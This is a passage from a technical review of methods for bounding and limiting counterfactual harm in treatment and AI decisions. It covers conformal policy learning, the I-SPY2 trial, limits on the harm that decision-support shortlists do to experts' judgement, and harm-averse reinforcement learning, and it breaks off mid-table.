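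In an example from Scauda and colleagues, everyone starts on a treatment that gives 30% of people an outcome of 2 and the rest 0, for an average of 0.6. A second treatment gives everyone exactly 1. A third gives 60% of people 2 and the rest 0, so it has the highest average, 1.2, but it is less likely than the second to give at least 1. Moving everyone to the second treatment raises the average to 1 and causes an expected harm of 0.3, because 30% of people lose one point each. To reach the same average with the third treatment, the policymaker must move two-thirds of people to it, and the expected harm could be 0.4. The second treatment is therefore better if expected harm is limited to 0.3.

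Spending limits do not lead to leapfrogging either. The best treatment may be so expensive that a cheaper one gives more benefit per pound. When the limit is on harm instead, the best treatment never has the higher worst-case harm rate if the conditions hold.

### The I-SPY2 breast cancer trial

Scauda and colleagues applied their ranking to I-SPY2, a trial that compares drugs given before surgery for breast cancer. Their data cover 987 patients in ten arms, including a shared control arm. The outcome is a complete response, which means no invasive cancer remains at surgery. They divided the patients into four subtypes by whether the tumour has hormone receptors (HR) and whether it has high levels of the protein HER2. A tumour with neither is called triple-negative.

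A switch harms a patient who would have had a complete response on the current arm but would not have one on the best arm for her subtype. The raw response rates give the following scores for patients on the control arm:

| Subtype | Control | Best arm | t | U | t/U |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Triple-negative | 19% | 66% | 0.47 | 0.19 | 2.5 |
| HR-positive, HER2-positive | 16% | 51% | 0.36 | 0.16 | 2.3 |
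| HR-negative, HER2-positive | 42% | 80% | 0.38 | 0.20 | 1.9 |
| HR-positive, HER2-negative | 15% | 30% | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1.0 |

Because some cells are small, Scauda and colleagues sorted the cells into tiers instead of relying on exact ranks. They put one cell above another only if, given the data, the probability that its score was higher exceeded 70%. Ranking by treatment effect puts only one cell in the top tier, triple-negative patients on the control arm. Ranking by t/U puts three control-arm cells there, including that one. They suggest that regulators could use such tiers, after clinical review, to decide which treatments to discontinue for which subtypes.

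There is not yet enough data to support such decisions. The control arm had only 12 patients with HR-negative, HER2-positive tumours. Scauda and colleagues simulated trials with the same cell sizes, using response rates estimated from the real data, and found that the estimated ranking recovered only about half of the true top three or top six cells. I-SPY2 also assigned patients to arms partly on the basis of earlier results and more detailed biomarkers, so the raw rates in different arms may not be comparable. Scauda and colleagues present the analysis as an illustration, not as clinical advice.

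The choice of ranking mattered in the simulations. Even with unlimited data, the rankings by effect and by t/U had a correlation of only 0.61, where 1 means identical order.

### Treating harm as a hypothesis to test

A knapsack policy can exceed its limit if its estimates of t and U are wrong. Jin and Egami's *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* presents a method that keeps to the limit even if the estimates are poor. The method builds on conformal prediction, a family of techniques that compare a new case with past cases to obtain guarantees without assuming a correct model.

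For each new person, the method tests the hypothesis that treatment would harm them, and treats only if it can reject that hypothesis. The probability that treatment would harm the person and that the p-value is also at or below the limit must be no greater than the limit. Such a p-value is hard to construct because nobody knows which trial participants the treatment harmed, so the analyst has no confirmed cases to compare with the new person.

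In a trial that assigns treatment by a fair coin flip, the method works as follows:

1. Split the participants at random into a training set and a calibration set. Use the training set to fit models that predict m0 and m1 from a person's characteristics, and compute estimates of t and U from them.
2. In the calibration set, flag every treated participant who did badly and every untreated participant who did well. These are the people whom treatment might harm.
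3. For each type of person, keep participants from only one arm, the one with the smaller predicted share of flags. Jin and Egami call this selective calibration.
4. Count the flagged participants among those kept whose estimated t/U is at least as high as the new person's. Add 1, and divide by the number kept plus 1. The result is the p-value.
5. Treat the new person if the p-value is at or below the limit and the predicted effect is positive.

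The flags are observable proxies for harm. A person harmed by treatment would do badly with it and well without it, so they get a flag in either arm. Many people whom treatment doesn't harm get flags too. In the running example, 20% of treated participants and 50% of untreated ones would have a flag, while treatment harms at most 20% of all participants.

Selective calibration removes as many unnecessary flags as the data allow. A treated participant is flagged with probability 1 - m1 and an untreated one with probability m0, and U is the smaller of the two. Keeping the arm with fewer flags therefore makes the flagged share equal to U if the predictions are right. A coin flip decides the arm, so every participant has a one-half chance of being in the arm the analyst keeps, and the remaining participants are still representative of the population.

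### Why the limit holds

Suppose the analyst keeps 199 participants and sets the limit at 5%. If k flagged participants score at least as high as the new person, the p-value is (1 + k)/200. The policy therefore treats the new person only if k is 9 or less.

Suppose we could see which of the 200 people, including the new person, the treatment would harm, and we lined those people up by score, highest first. If the new person is in the line and k is 9 or less, they must be among the first ten, because every participant ahead of them has a flag. All 200 people are random draws from the same population, so the new person is no more likely than anyone else to be in one of those ten places. The probability that the policy treats the new person and harms them is therefore at most 10/200, or 5%.

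This argument holds even if the predictions are inaccurate. The predictions determine the scores and the choice of arm, so poor predictions lead the policy to treat the wrong people or too few people, but they do not raise the harm rate above the limit. If the predictions become accurate as the sample grows, the policy approaches the best possible one, which treats people in order of t/U.

The guarantee holds on average over repeated trials and new people, so the policy from a single trial could exceed the limit if its calibration set happens to contain few flags. The sample must also be large enough for the p-value to reach the limit. With a limit of 2.5%, the method treats nobody if the analyst keeps fewer than 39 participants. The new people must come from the same population as the trial participants, unless the analyst can reweight the participants to match them.

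In trials that do not split participants evenly, the method weights each participant to restore the balance. With observational data, the analyst must estimate these weights. The limit then holds only approximately and in large samples, if either the weights or the outcome predictions are right. When Jin and Egami deliberately made both wrong, the harm rate could rise moderately above the limit.

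### Simulations

Jin and Egami simulated randomised trials with 500 to 2,000 participants, using the coupling that produces the most harm and a 10% limit on the harm rate. They compared the conformal method with Li and colleagues' method, a decision tree that maximises the average outcome, and a plug-in method that treats people in order of their estimated U until the estimated total reaches the limit. The harm rate went far above 10% with all three alternatives but stayed close to 10% with the conformal method. The limit still held in the two of the four settings where the models could not use some of the characteristics that affected the outcome.

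The comparison puts Li and colleagues' method at a disadvantage, because the simulated population violates the assumption that the method requires. The decision tree is not designed to limit harm. The plug-in method's failure is more informative, because that method is designed to meet the same worst-case limit and fails only through estimation error. It selects people with a low estimated U, so it probably favours those for whom the model underestimates the harm.

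Jin and Egami also tested a version of their method that ranks people by lowest U instead of by t/U, to treat as many as possible. In most simulations the two versions made similar decisions. They differed when half the population had a large treatment effect and a fairly large U, and the other half had small values of both. Under a limit of 1%, the version that ranks by t/U used most of its budget on the half with the large effect and treated fewer people overall.

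### AI conversations about conspiracy theories

The same paper's real-world application uses data from an experiment by Costello and colleagues. Each participant described a conspiracy theory and rated their belief in it. A GPT model then either tried to talk them out of the theory or had a neutral conversation with them, and they rated their belief again. In the original study, the persuasive conversations reduced belief by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted for at least two months.

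Jin and Egami counted a final rating below 50 as success, so the persuasive conversation harms a person if they would have ended below 50 after a neutral conversation but not after the persuasive one. Jin and Egami used 80% of the participants for training and calibration, and the other 667 to test policies that decide who should have the persuasive conversation. In this test group, the success rate was 27.4% with the persuasive conversation and 10.0% with the neutral one. The limit on the harm rate was 2.5%.

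| Policy | People treated | Estimated worst-case harm rate | Estimated success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0 | 10.0% |
| Treat 2.5% at random | 16 | 0.1% | 10.4% |
| Conformal, ranked by t/U | 605 | 2.5% | 25.4% |
| Conformal, ranked by lowest U | 615 | 2.1% | 25.0% |
| Treat everybody | 667 | 3.9% | 27.4% |

Based on the overall success rates alone, the harm rate could be as high as 10%. Using participants' characteristics lowers the estimated worst case to 3.9%, which is why the conformal policy can treat nine people in ten under such a strict limit. Treating a random 2.5% of people would also satisfy the limit, since a policy cannot harm more people than it treats, but this would bring almost no benefit.

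The policy ranked by t/U withholds the conversation from 62 people, which by these estimates avoids up to 10 cases of harm and gives up about 13 successes. But the worst-case harm rate from treating everybody has a standard error of 1.1 percentage points, so the data do not clearly show that it exceeds 2.5%. The true harm rate could also be well below the worst case under every policy.

The policy mostly selects people who began with firm beliefs. They are unlikely to drop below 50 after a neutral conversation, so there are few such drops for the persuasive conversation to prevent. Familiarity with AI and trust in it made little difference to who was selected. The cutoff at 50 excludes some changes that a policymaker might consider harmful. If the persuasive conversation raises someone's belief from 80 to 95, the analysis counts no harm, because that person would have been above 50 either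 way.

Jin and Egami argue that limits like this matter for AI interventions because an automated system may apply the same rule to very many people. The limit applies to the expected share of people harmed, so the permitted number of people harmed grows with the number the system reaches.

### Limiting the harm an AI tool does to its users' judgement

A harm limit can also apply to the design of an AI tool. In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) study tools that help an expert classify something, such as a skin condition, by showing a shortlist of labels from which the expert must choose. This can make experts more accurate on average, because they do not have to judge when to trust the tool. But if the list omits the right label, an expert who would have found it alone will get it wrong.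 The tool has then done harm compared with the expert's unaided judgement.

A threshold sets the length of the lists, which can range from only the label that the AI model ranks most likely to every label. When a list contains every label, the expert is in effect working alone and the tool can do no harm. The designer has to find thresholds that keep the harm rate below a limit, using only a record of what experts decided without the tool.

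The data on unaided decisions do not include what the same experts would have chosen from a list, so Straitouri and colleagues assume "counterfactual monotonicity", which means that shortening a list that still contains the right label never turns an expert's right answer into a wrong one. Harm then occurs only when the expert would have been right unaided and the list omits the right label. The designer can count these cases without deploying the tool. For n past cases, they add 1 to the count, divide by n + 1, and pick a threshold at which the result is within the limit. This method is also conformal, and it keeps the expected harm rate within the limit in finite samples.

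No experiment can verify counterfactual monotonicity, because it compares two decisions by the same expert on the same case. Straitouri and colleagues therefore also consider "interventional monotonicity", which requires only that shortening such a list does not lower experts' average success rate. An experiment can check this assumption, but the assumption gives only bounds on the harm rate. The lower bound is the harm rate under counterfactual monotonicity. The upper bound also counts every case in which the expert is wrong when working alone and the list contains the right label.

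That upper bound can be very loose, and Straitouri and colleagues acknowledge that the gap between their bounds is often large. In one of their experiments, experts working alone were right about 77% of the time. The upper bound on harm is therefore about 23% when the list contains every label, even though a full list cannot harm anybody.

The experiments used noisy photographs with 16 possible labels. One dataset had 32,431 classifications by 145 people working alone, and the other had 194,407 by 2,751 people using shortlists. The experiments tested harm limits of 1% and 5%, assuming counterfactual monotonicity. The method usually selected only thresholds that kept within the limit, but it often rejected others that would also have done so. In tests of five AI models on the first dataset, using the noisiest images in the main comparison, the threshold that made people most accurate always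 broke the 1% limit, so a designer who insists on that limit must accept a less accurate tool.

Counterfactual monotonicity is more plausible for these shortlists than for AI assistance in general, because the tool only removes options. Jin and Egami cite experiments where access to AI made skilled consultants less productive on difficult tasks, and where generative AI without guardrails harmed high-school students' learning in mathematics. A chatbot can mislead someone who would otherwise have been right, even when it leaves every option open. The designer of such a tool could run a randomised trial of access and use conformal policy learning to decide who should get it.

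## Decisions taken in sequence

A doctor treating a chronic illness chooses a treatment at every visit, and each choice affects the patient's condition at the next one. The usual model for such problems is the Markov decision process. At each step the system is in some state, such as a patient's latest test results. An agent chooses an action and receives a reward, and the system moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the current state and the action. Here a policy assigns an action to every state.

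The agent tries to collect a high total reward, usually multiplying later rewards by a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, for each step of delay. The value of taking action a in state s is the reward now plus the discounted value of wherever the action leads. This is the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = average over next states s' of [R + γ × Q(s', a')]

where R is the reward and a' is the policy's action in s'.

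### Harm at each step or over the whole course

Richens and colleagues make the agent harm-averse by subtracting a penalty from each reward:

Q(s, a) = average over s' of [R - w × h + γ × Q(s', a')]

Here h is the harm done in this one step, defined as before but with the step's reward in place of utility. The baseline is whatever standard treatment rules prescribe in the current state.

This harm-averse Bellman equation compares only one step's rewards. It also starts each comparison from the current state, even if the agent's own earlier actions led to it. As a result, it can miss harm entirely.

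Suppose that treatment 2 from the running example acts slowly, and the doctor decides at a first visit whether to give it. By the second visit, 80% of treated patients are strong, compared with 50% of untreated patients, and the rest are weak. 10% of patients would be strong without the treatment but weak with it. At the second visit every patient receives standard care, after which strong patients survive and weak patients die. Only survival counts, and there is no discounting.

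At the first visit the reward is zero whatever the doctor does, so h is zero. At the second visit the doctor gives standard care, which is the baseline, so h is zero again. The treatment therefore scores 0.3 at every harm weight w under the step-by-step comparison. If we compare whole courses of treatment instead, one patient in ten dies who would have lived, and the score is 0.3 - 0.1w. A doctor with w = 4 would give the treatment under the step-by-step comparison but withhold it under the whole-course comparison.

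The disagreement can also go the other way. Say an operation lowers every patient's well-being by one unit this month and raises it by three units next month. It leaves everybody better off, so it does no harm over the whole course. The harm-averse Bellman equation still counts one unit of harm in the first month. The operation scores 2 - w, so the doctor refuses it whenever the harm weight w is above 2.

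In *Do No Harm*, Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker (2024) depart from Richens and colleagues' definition because danger can take several steps to appear. A vehicle may already be going too fast for the next bend while it is still on the road. At each state the agent visits, they compare the worst safety violation still to come under the learned policy with the worst still to come under a safe default policy, such as braking. Both policies start from the same state and face the same random events. Only the excess counts as harm, so the agent receives no penalty for a crash that braking could not have prevented. They require the expected harm to be zero, and training raises the penalty until the agent meets that condition.

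This method would detect the harm from the slow-acting treatment at the first visit, but it requires knowing how the same random events would have played out under the default policy. Vaskov and colleagues train their agents in a simulator, which can replay those events. Medical records don't contain those events, so for patients the analyst can again only bound the harm.

### Bounding what would have happened on an observed path

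In *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) start from a path that has already happened, such as one patient's states and treatments up to their death, and ask how other actions would have turned out for that patient. Their method extends the one in their 2025 paper, *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, which was for processes with known transition probabilities.

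For each step of the path, the analyst bounds the probability that the system would have moved to some state if it had been in a given state and the agent had taken a given action. What happened at that step is evidence about the hidden causes. Let q be the ordinary probability of the move that occurred, and p the ordinary probability of the alternative move. Without further assumptions, the counterfactual probability of the alternative lies between

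max(0, (p + q - 1)/q) and min(1, p/q)

These are Fréchet's bounds on the probability that both moves happen, divided by q. In the running example, q = 0.8 for a treated patient who recovered, and the probability of recovery without treatment is p = 0.5. The chance that this patient would also have recovered untreated is therefore between 0.375 and 0.625. For a treated patient who died, q = 0.2 and the chance of recovery if untreated is between 0 and 1, the same range as across the three models earlier.

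Bounds that wide are of little use over many steps, so Lally and colleagues add two assumptions. Counterfactual stability means that a different state or action would have led to another possible outcome only if it makes that outcome more likely relative to the observed one. Counterfactual monotonicity means that observing an outcome cannot make it less likely under a different action, and that failing to observe a possible outcome cannot make it more likely.

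The assumptions strongly affect conclusions about harm. Withholding the treatment raises the probability of death from 0.2 to 0.5 and lowers that of recovery from 0.8 to 0.5, so under counterfactual stability every patient who dies on the treatment would certainly have died without it. This leaves only the no-harm model. For a yes/no outcome, stability amounts to the ordinary monotonicity assumption, and it rules out harm from any treatment that does better on average. An analyst worried about harm should therefore drop the stability assumption, which the method allows. In the 2025 experiments, dropping both assumptions widened the average interval only from 0.55 to 0.65 in the noisiest environment, and by less in the others.

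### The pessimistic policy

The intervals for all the steps form an interval counterfactual decision process. To find a policy for it, the algorithm works backwards from the last step. For each state and action, it picks the transition probabilities inside the intervals that give the lowest expected total from there on. It gives every next state its minimum probability, then assigns the remaining probability to the worst states first. In each state, the policy takes the action whose lowest expected total is highest.

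The 2026 version also counts how many actions differ from those on the observed path, so it can find the fewest changes that would have guaranteed an expected total above a target in every model considered.

This is maximin applied to total reward. The agent gives lost and gained units of reward equal weight, and the calculation uses no baseline action. The policy is also retrospective. It uses the observed path as evidence about luck that nobody could have known in advance, so it helps explain a failure but isn't a treatment plan for the next patient. A harm-averse version would need a harm penalty in the reward, which Lally and colleagues do not add.

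The 2025 method takes the ordinary transition probabilities as known. The newer method estimates them from recorded paths and gives each a confidence interval to allow for sampling error. The intervals are wide enough that all of them contain the true values at once with a chosen probability, which was 90% in the experiments. The counterfactual bounds use the least favourable values in these intervals. Suppose that the 80% recovery rate came from 100 patients, with a confidence interval from 72% to 88%, and that the untreated rate is exactly 50%. The bounds for the patient who recovered widen from 0.375 and 0.625 to about 0.31 and 0.69. The 90% guarantee also applies to the counterfactual process, provided the analyst knows which transitions are possible and the two causal assumptions hold.

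### What the experiments found

One test environment is a four-by-four grid in which an agent tries to reach a goal in the far corner while avoiding a fire in the middle. The agent moves in its chosen direction 90% of the time in the easier version and 40% of the time in the noisier one, and otherwise moves in a random direction.

Lally and colleagues sampled 100 paths from a mediocre policy and, for each path, bounded what the best policy would have achieved. If the method is right, the average bounds should enclose the best policy's true value, which the researchers knew from the simulator. The table shows the average lower and upper bounds.

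| Transition probabilities | Easier grid | Noisier grid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Estimated from 10,000 paths | 183 to 398 | -284 to 144 |
| Estimated from 100,000 paths | 228 to 392 | -232 to 125 |
| Estimated from 1,000,000 paths | 241 to 389 | -221 to 119 |
| Known exactly | 249 to 387 | -192 to 102 |
| True value | 333 | -40.1 |

The bounds enclose the true value every time. With a million paths, sampling error adds little to their width on the easier grid. The gap between 249 and 387 remains even when the analyst knows every transition probability.

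Many earlier studies avoided such gaps by assuming the Gumbel-max causal model. It gives each possible next state a random score, adds the logarithm of that state's probability, and moves to the state with the highest sum. Keeping the scores and changing the action then gives a definite counterfactual answer, but other causal models fit the data equally well.

Lally and colleagues compared the two kinds of policy by their worst-case value across the models their intervals allow. On the easier grid, the interval policy learned from 100,000 paths scored 283 on average and the Gumbel-max policy scored 227. On the noisier grid the scores were -22 and -57, and in an aircraft collision-avoidance task they were -25 and -78. The interval policy should score higher on this measure because its method maximises worst-case value, but the comparison shows how much worse a policy can do if the assumed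 model is wrong. Under other models the Gumbel-max policy may do better. In the 2025 experiments, which included simulated treatment of sepsis, Lally and colleagues found that the Gumbel-max policy did better on average after one path that had ended in disaster, though neither policy reliably improved on what had happened.

The Gumbel-max model also tended to underestimate how many actions had to change. According to the interval method, changing one action on a path that ended in the fire would have kept the agent out of the fire in most cases, but the agent would never have reached the goal. With two changes, it would have reached the goal more than 60% of the time, even in an unfavourable model.

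### Assuming the coupling instead

*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026) penalises harm. In its opening example, four patients each face two decisions between surgery and medication. Surgery both times gives the highest total outcome, 30, but in half the cases the patient would have done better on medication. Using surgery only the first time lowers the total to 29 and halves the harm.

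The paper measures harm in each state by the harm rate, which here counts any outcome worse than the reference action's, and by expected harm, which it calls the "harm value". Most of the analysis uses the harm rate. The objective at each step is the outcome minus β times the harm rate, where β serves as the harm weight. As in Richens and colleagues' equation, each comparison with the reference action covers one step from the current state.

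Learning takes two stages. In the first, the analyst estimates the harm rate for every recorded state and action, and subtracts the penalty from the recorded outcome. The second uses fitted Q-iteration, a standard algorithm. It starts from a guess at the value of each action in each state, adds the discounted value of the best next action to each penalised outcome, and fits a regression to the sums. The fitted regression becomes the new guess, and the algorithm repeats the step many times. Because the penalty is already in the data, other learning algorithms would work in the second stage too.

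Two assumptions allow the first stage to give a single number for harm. One is that the recorded state includes every common cause of the action and what follows it, which lets the data reveal the average and spread of outcomes under each action. The other fixes the coupling. In the version that the paper uses, a person's two potential outcomes follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation ρ that the analyst chooses. The harm rate is then

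Φ((mean under reference - mean under action) / σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z, and σ is the standard deviation of the difference between the two outcomes. A higher ρ makes σ smaller.

The choice of ρ can determine the result. Suppose an action raises the average outcome by 0.3, and outcomes under both actions have a standard deviation of 1. The harm rate is 42% at ρ = 0, 38% at ρ = 0.5, 25% at ρ = 0.9 and zero at ρ = 1. The data contain no information about ρ. The paper sensibly recommends trying several values. But its policy maximises the objective for one value at a time, so it offers no protection if a different value is correct.

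The paper's main theorem bounds how far the learned policy can fall short of the best policy for the penalised objective. The bound is the sum of the error in the estimated harm rates, the sampling error of the regressions, and the error from the initial guess, which shrinks with every repetition. The bound is much weaker for long horizons because the error in the harm rates is multiplied by 1/(1 - γ)², which is 100 at γ = 0.9 and 10,000 at γ = 0.99. A second theorem limits how far the learned policy's harm can differ from that of the best penalised policy, as long as few states have two almost equally good actions. Neither theorem guarantees that harm stays below a fixed cap, and both measure harm using the assumed correlation.

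In simulations with a linear model, a light penalty cut average harm from 0.126 to 0.070 and lowered the outcome only from 2.30 to 2.26. Raising β from 0.5 to 0.9 left harm unchanged at 0.043 but reduced the outcome from 1.71 to 0.98, below the 1.55 achieved by a policy that chose at random.

These simulations are an easy test of the harm estimates because they set ρ to 1 and gave outcomes the same spread under both actions. Under the formula, the harm rate in each state is then either 0 or 1, depending on which action has the higher average, so the action that is better on average never harms a minority of people in that state.

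The paper also applies the method to 8,916 synthetic HIV patients, each with 60 months of records and four possible drug combinations. The next table gives results at ρ = 0.

| Policy | Estimated outcome | Estimated harm rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No harm penalty | 6.06 | 26.8% |
| β = 3 | 5.32 | 12.2% |
| β = 5 | 5.11 | 8.1% |
| β = 7 | 5.10 | 6.5% |
| Past treatment decisions | 3.35 | 38.3% |

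At β = 5 the policy avoids about 70% of the estimated harm and gives up 16% of the outcome. The results for the penalised policies are similar at ρ = 0.5 and ρ = 1. But the paper lists the same harm rate for the unpenalised policy, 26.8%, at all three correlations, and its formula makes that rate depend on ρ. The reported figures may understate how sensitive the results are to the choice of ρ.

### A separate worst case at every step

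An agent that does not assume a coupling has to decide whether the worst case may change from one step to the next. In their 2025 paper, Lally and colleagues proved that when the transition probabilities are known, every process inside the intervals for an observed path comes from some valid causal model. They claim less in their 2026 paper, where each probability has its own interval, so the set may contain combinations of probabilities that no single compatible model produces, and the worst case over the set is conservative.

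The effect can be large. Suppose the illness in the running example is recurring and non-fatal, with the same recovery rates of 80% with treatment and 50% without. A patient has taken the treatment in 100 episodes and recovered in 80 of them. With no added assumptions, the bounds imply that the patient would have recovered in between 30 (80 × 0.375 + 20 × 0) and 70 (80 × 0.625 + 20 × 1) of those episodes without it. But every model that keeps one coupling throughout gives 50, because half of untreated episodes end in recovery. This includes the no-harm model (80 × 0.625 + 20 × 0) and the 20% model (80 × 0.375 + 20 × 1).

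Reaching 30 requires the 20% model to hold in every episode where the patient recovered and the no-harm model to hold in all the others. The shortfall grows in proportion to the number of episodes, so its average per episode does not shrink as the record gets longer.

The grid results have a similar explanation. In any one causal model that fits the known transition probabilities, the best policy's counterfactual values average 333 over all the paths the mediocre policy might produce. The calculation gives the lower figure of 249 because it can use a different worst-case model for each path.

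Uncertainty also compounds when success requires getting through every step, even if the same model holds throughout. A patient who recovered in one treated episode would also have recovered untreated with a probability between 37.5% and 62.5%, so the upper bound is 1.7 times the lower. For five recoveries in a row, the probability that all five would have happened without treatment is between 0.7% and 9.5%, a ratio of nearly 13.

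For a harm penalty, the effect depends on how the agent adds up harm. Richens and colleagues suggest penalizing the upper bound on harm when the causal model is unknown. If a doctor applies this penalty at every step of the harm-averse Bellman equation, with w = 2 and no discounting, each episode scores -0.1, the worst case found earlier for a single decision. Ten episodes total -1, and the doctor never prescribes the drug.

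The doctor can instead compare whole courses of ten episodes, so that a patient is harmed only if they recover fewer times with the drug than without it. If the episodes are independent, the expected harm is greatest in the 20% model, at about 0.14 recoveries per patient, compared with 2 when harm is added up episode by episode. The drug brings three extra recoveries on average, so subtracting twice the expected harm gives a score of 3 - 2 × 0.14, or about 2.7, and the doctor prescribes it.

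The lower figure for whole-course harm depends on reactions being independent from one episode to the next. If the same 20% of patients react badly every time, perhaps because of a gene, their losses never cancel out. The whole-course harm is then also 2, and the step-by-step caution is justified. A Markov decision process excludes this possibility unless the state records the trait, because it treats chance in each episode as independent of earlier episodes. A doctor who relies on the lower figure therefore needs evidence that bad reactions don't keep happening to the same people.

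## Measuring how cautious the rules are and narrowing the bounds

A rule that guards against every compatible model will sometimes withhold a worthwhile treatment. How much benefit is lost depends on the rule and on the width of the harm interval. A decision-maker who finds a rule too cautious can choose another, or look for data and assumptions that narrow the interval.

### Three measures of caution

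One measure of caution is the number of patients whom treatment would save but whom the rule leaves untreated. Nobody can identify these patients, but the data bound their number, since the saved share is t + e. Jin and Egami use a simpler measure, the share of people a policy treats, which they call its power.

Another measure is how much a rule lowers the average outcome compared with treating every group that benefits on average. This difference depends only on success rates, so a trial can measure it.

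The last measure is the distance from the oracle rule, which a doctor who knew e would follow. It comes from the formula that Ben-Michael and colleagues use to compare the expected utility of two policies. Wherever a rule disagrees with the oracle rule about treatment, it loses the absolute value of t - w × e. The table shows all three measures for 100 patients in the running example at w = 2.

| | Maximin | Regret, with coin | Regret, no coin |
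| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patients treated | 0 | 75 | 100 |
| Patients it could have saved but leaves untreated | 30 to 50 | 7.5 to 12.5 | 0 |
| Recoveries given up | 30 | 7.5 | 0 |
| Distance from oracle, no-harm model | 0.3 | 0.075 | 0 |
| Distance from oracle, 10% model | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0 |
| Distance from oracle, 20% model | 0 | 0.075 | 0.1 |

Withholding treatment under maximin is a serious mistake in the no-harm model but the right decision in the 20% model. Researchers can distinguish these cases only by the distance from the oracle rule, which they can compute in simulations, where they know the true e. For real patients, they can compute only the largest possible value of this distance, which is the worst-case regret.

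The count of lost recoveries combines losses from harm aversion with losses from not knowing e. Suppose the 10% model is true. At w = 4 the oracle rule would also withhold treatment, because 0.3 - 4 × 0.1 is negative, so all 30 lost recoveries are due to harm aversion. At w = 2 the oracle rule would treat, so maximin loses the same 30 recoveries only because the doctor doesn't know e. Nobody can separate the two kinds of loss with real patients, as in the catheterisation study.

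Maximin's excess caution can also be expressed as a larger harm weight. When treatment does better on average, maximin treats if t is at least w × U, while the oracle rule treats if t is at least w × e. A maximin doctor therefore acts like an oracle doctor whose harm weight is w × U/e. In the 10% model, that weight is 2w. If the treatment harmed only 1% of patients, it would be 20w.

### What determines the width

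The width of the harm interval, U - L, is the smallest of m0, m1, 1 - m0 and 1 - m1. To see why, suppose treatment does at least as well as the baseline. Then L = 0, and the width is U, the smaller of m0 and 1 - m1. This is also the smallest of the four, because m1 is at least m0 and 1 - m0 is at least 1 - m1. If treatment does worse, L = m0 - m1. Subtracting this from m0 and from 1 - m1 leaves m1 and 1 - m0, so the width is the smaller of these two. It is again the smallest of the four, because m1 is now less than m0 and 1 - m0 is less than 1 - m1.

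The notation of Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, leads to an equivalent formula:

U - L = (1 - |t| - |m0 + m1 - 1|) / 2

In the running example, the width is (1 - 0.3 - 0.3)/2 = 0.2. The width is at most one half, and it shrinks as the effect grows in either direction or as success becomes very common or very rare. A width of zero requires certainty, which Dawid and Senn call "a most unusual state of affairs".

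The width also limits the worst-case regret of a regret rule. The gain from treatment, t - w × e, ranges over an interval of length w × (U - L). When that interval includes zero, the rule's worst-case regret is at most half the length without a coin toss and a quarter with one. At w = 2 in the running example, these limits are 0.2 and 0.1, and the actual worst-case regrets are 0.1 and 0.075. Maximin's regret can be almost the whole length when the worst case is only just negative.

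A decision can be hard even when the interval is narrow. Suppose a preventive drug raises the share of people who stay well from 99% to 99.5%. Harm is at most half a percentage point, but the treatment effect is also only half a point, so maximin accepts the drug only for w up to 1. For a disease that kills 98% of untreated patients, a drug that saves half of them may harm up to 2% of patients. This interval is four times as wide, yet maximin accepts the drug for any w up to 24, because the treatment effect is so much larger than the possible harm.

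### Splitting patients into groups

Recorded characteristics can narrow the interval without assuming anything about the coupling. Suppose the patients in the running example belong to two groups of equal size that a doctor can tell apart.

| | Frail | Sturdy | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success rate untreated, m0 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Success rate treated, m1 | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
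| Treatment effect, t | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Upper bound on harm, U | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.075 |

The upper bound falls from 0.2 to 0.075. In the 20% model, everyone who dies on treatment would have lived without it. The split rules this out, because 35% of frail patients die on treatment and only 10% of frail patients would have lived without it.

The split also changes the decision. At w = 2, a doctor who follows maximin and sees only the averages treats nobody. With the groups separated, the doctor treats the frail patients, for whom t is 5.5 times U, but not the sturdy ones. The overall recovery rate is then 77.5%, so the doctor gives up 2.5 recoveries per 100 patients instead of 30.

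By Dawid and Senn's formulas, splitting patients into groups lowers the upper bound on average harm only if m0 + m1 is above 1 in some groups and below 1 in others. It raises the lower bound only if treatment helps some groups on average and hurts others. Suppose the success rates were 0.4 untreated and 0.7 treated in one group, and 0.6 and 0.9 in the other. The upper bounds would be 0.3 and 0.1, so their average would stay at 0.2. The split would still be useful, because at w = 2 the doctor would now treat the second group under maximin.

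Finer groups contain fewer patients, which makes their estimates noisier. The estimated upper bound on harm is the smaller of two such estimates and is too low on average, so an analysis with many small groups can make a treatment look safer than the data justify. Kallus offers some protection with an inference method that still gives valid, though conservative, bounds when most of the estimated functions are wrong.

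### Assuming how the two outcomes are related

An analyst can also narrow the interval by restricting the coupling. A mild restriction, which Li and colleagues' method for capping harm uses, is that the two potential outcomes have a non-negative correlation. The share who are well either way is then at least m0 × m1. Since that share equals m0 - e,

e ≤ m0 × (1 - m1)

In the running example, the upper bound falls from 0.2 to 0.1, and the highest weight at which maximin recommends treatment rises from 1.5 to 3. The assumption is reasonable if general health drives both outcomes. It fails if whatever helps patients survive the disease also makes them react badly to the drug, as in the 20% model, where the allergy affects only robust patients.

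How much the assumption helps depends on the success rates. The new bound is U multiplied by the larger of m0 and 1 - m1. For the sturdy patients that factor is 0.9, so their bound falls only slightly, from 0.05 to 0.045. For the frail patients it falls from 0.1 to 0.035. The average bound is then 0.04.

The analyst must make the assumption within each group to get this benefit. Assuming a non-negative correlation in the whole population would add nothing, because the split already lowers the upper bound to 0.075, below the 0.1 that the assumption allows. The group data therefore prove that the overall correlation is positive.

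Monotonicity, the assumption that treatment never harms anyone, lowers the bound to zero. Between no assumption and monotonicity lies a whole range, which analysts can explore with a sensitivity model. Scauda and colleagues use the odds ratio θ, defined by

well either way × ill either way = θ × saved × harmed

Writing the shares in terms of e gives an equation that one can solve for the harm probability:

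(m0 - e) × (1 - m1 - e) = θ × (t + e) × e

A larger θ means less harm, so a lower limit on θ gives an upper limit on e. The table shows the results for the running example without the split into groups.

| Odds ratio at least | Upper bound on harm | Maximin treats up to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (no assumption) | 0.20 | w = 1.5 |
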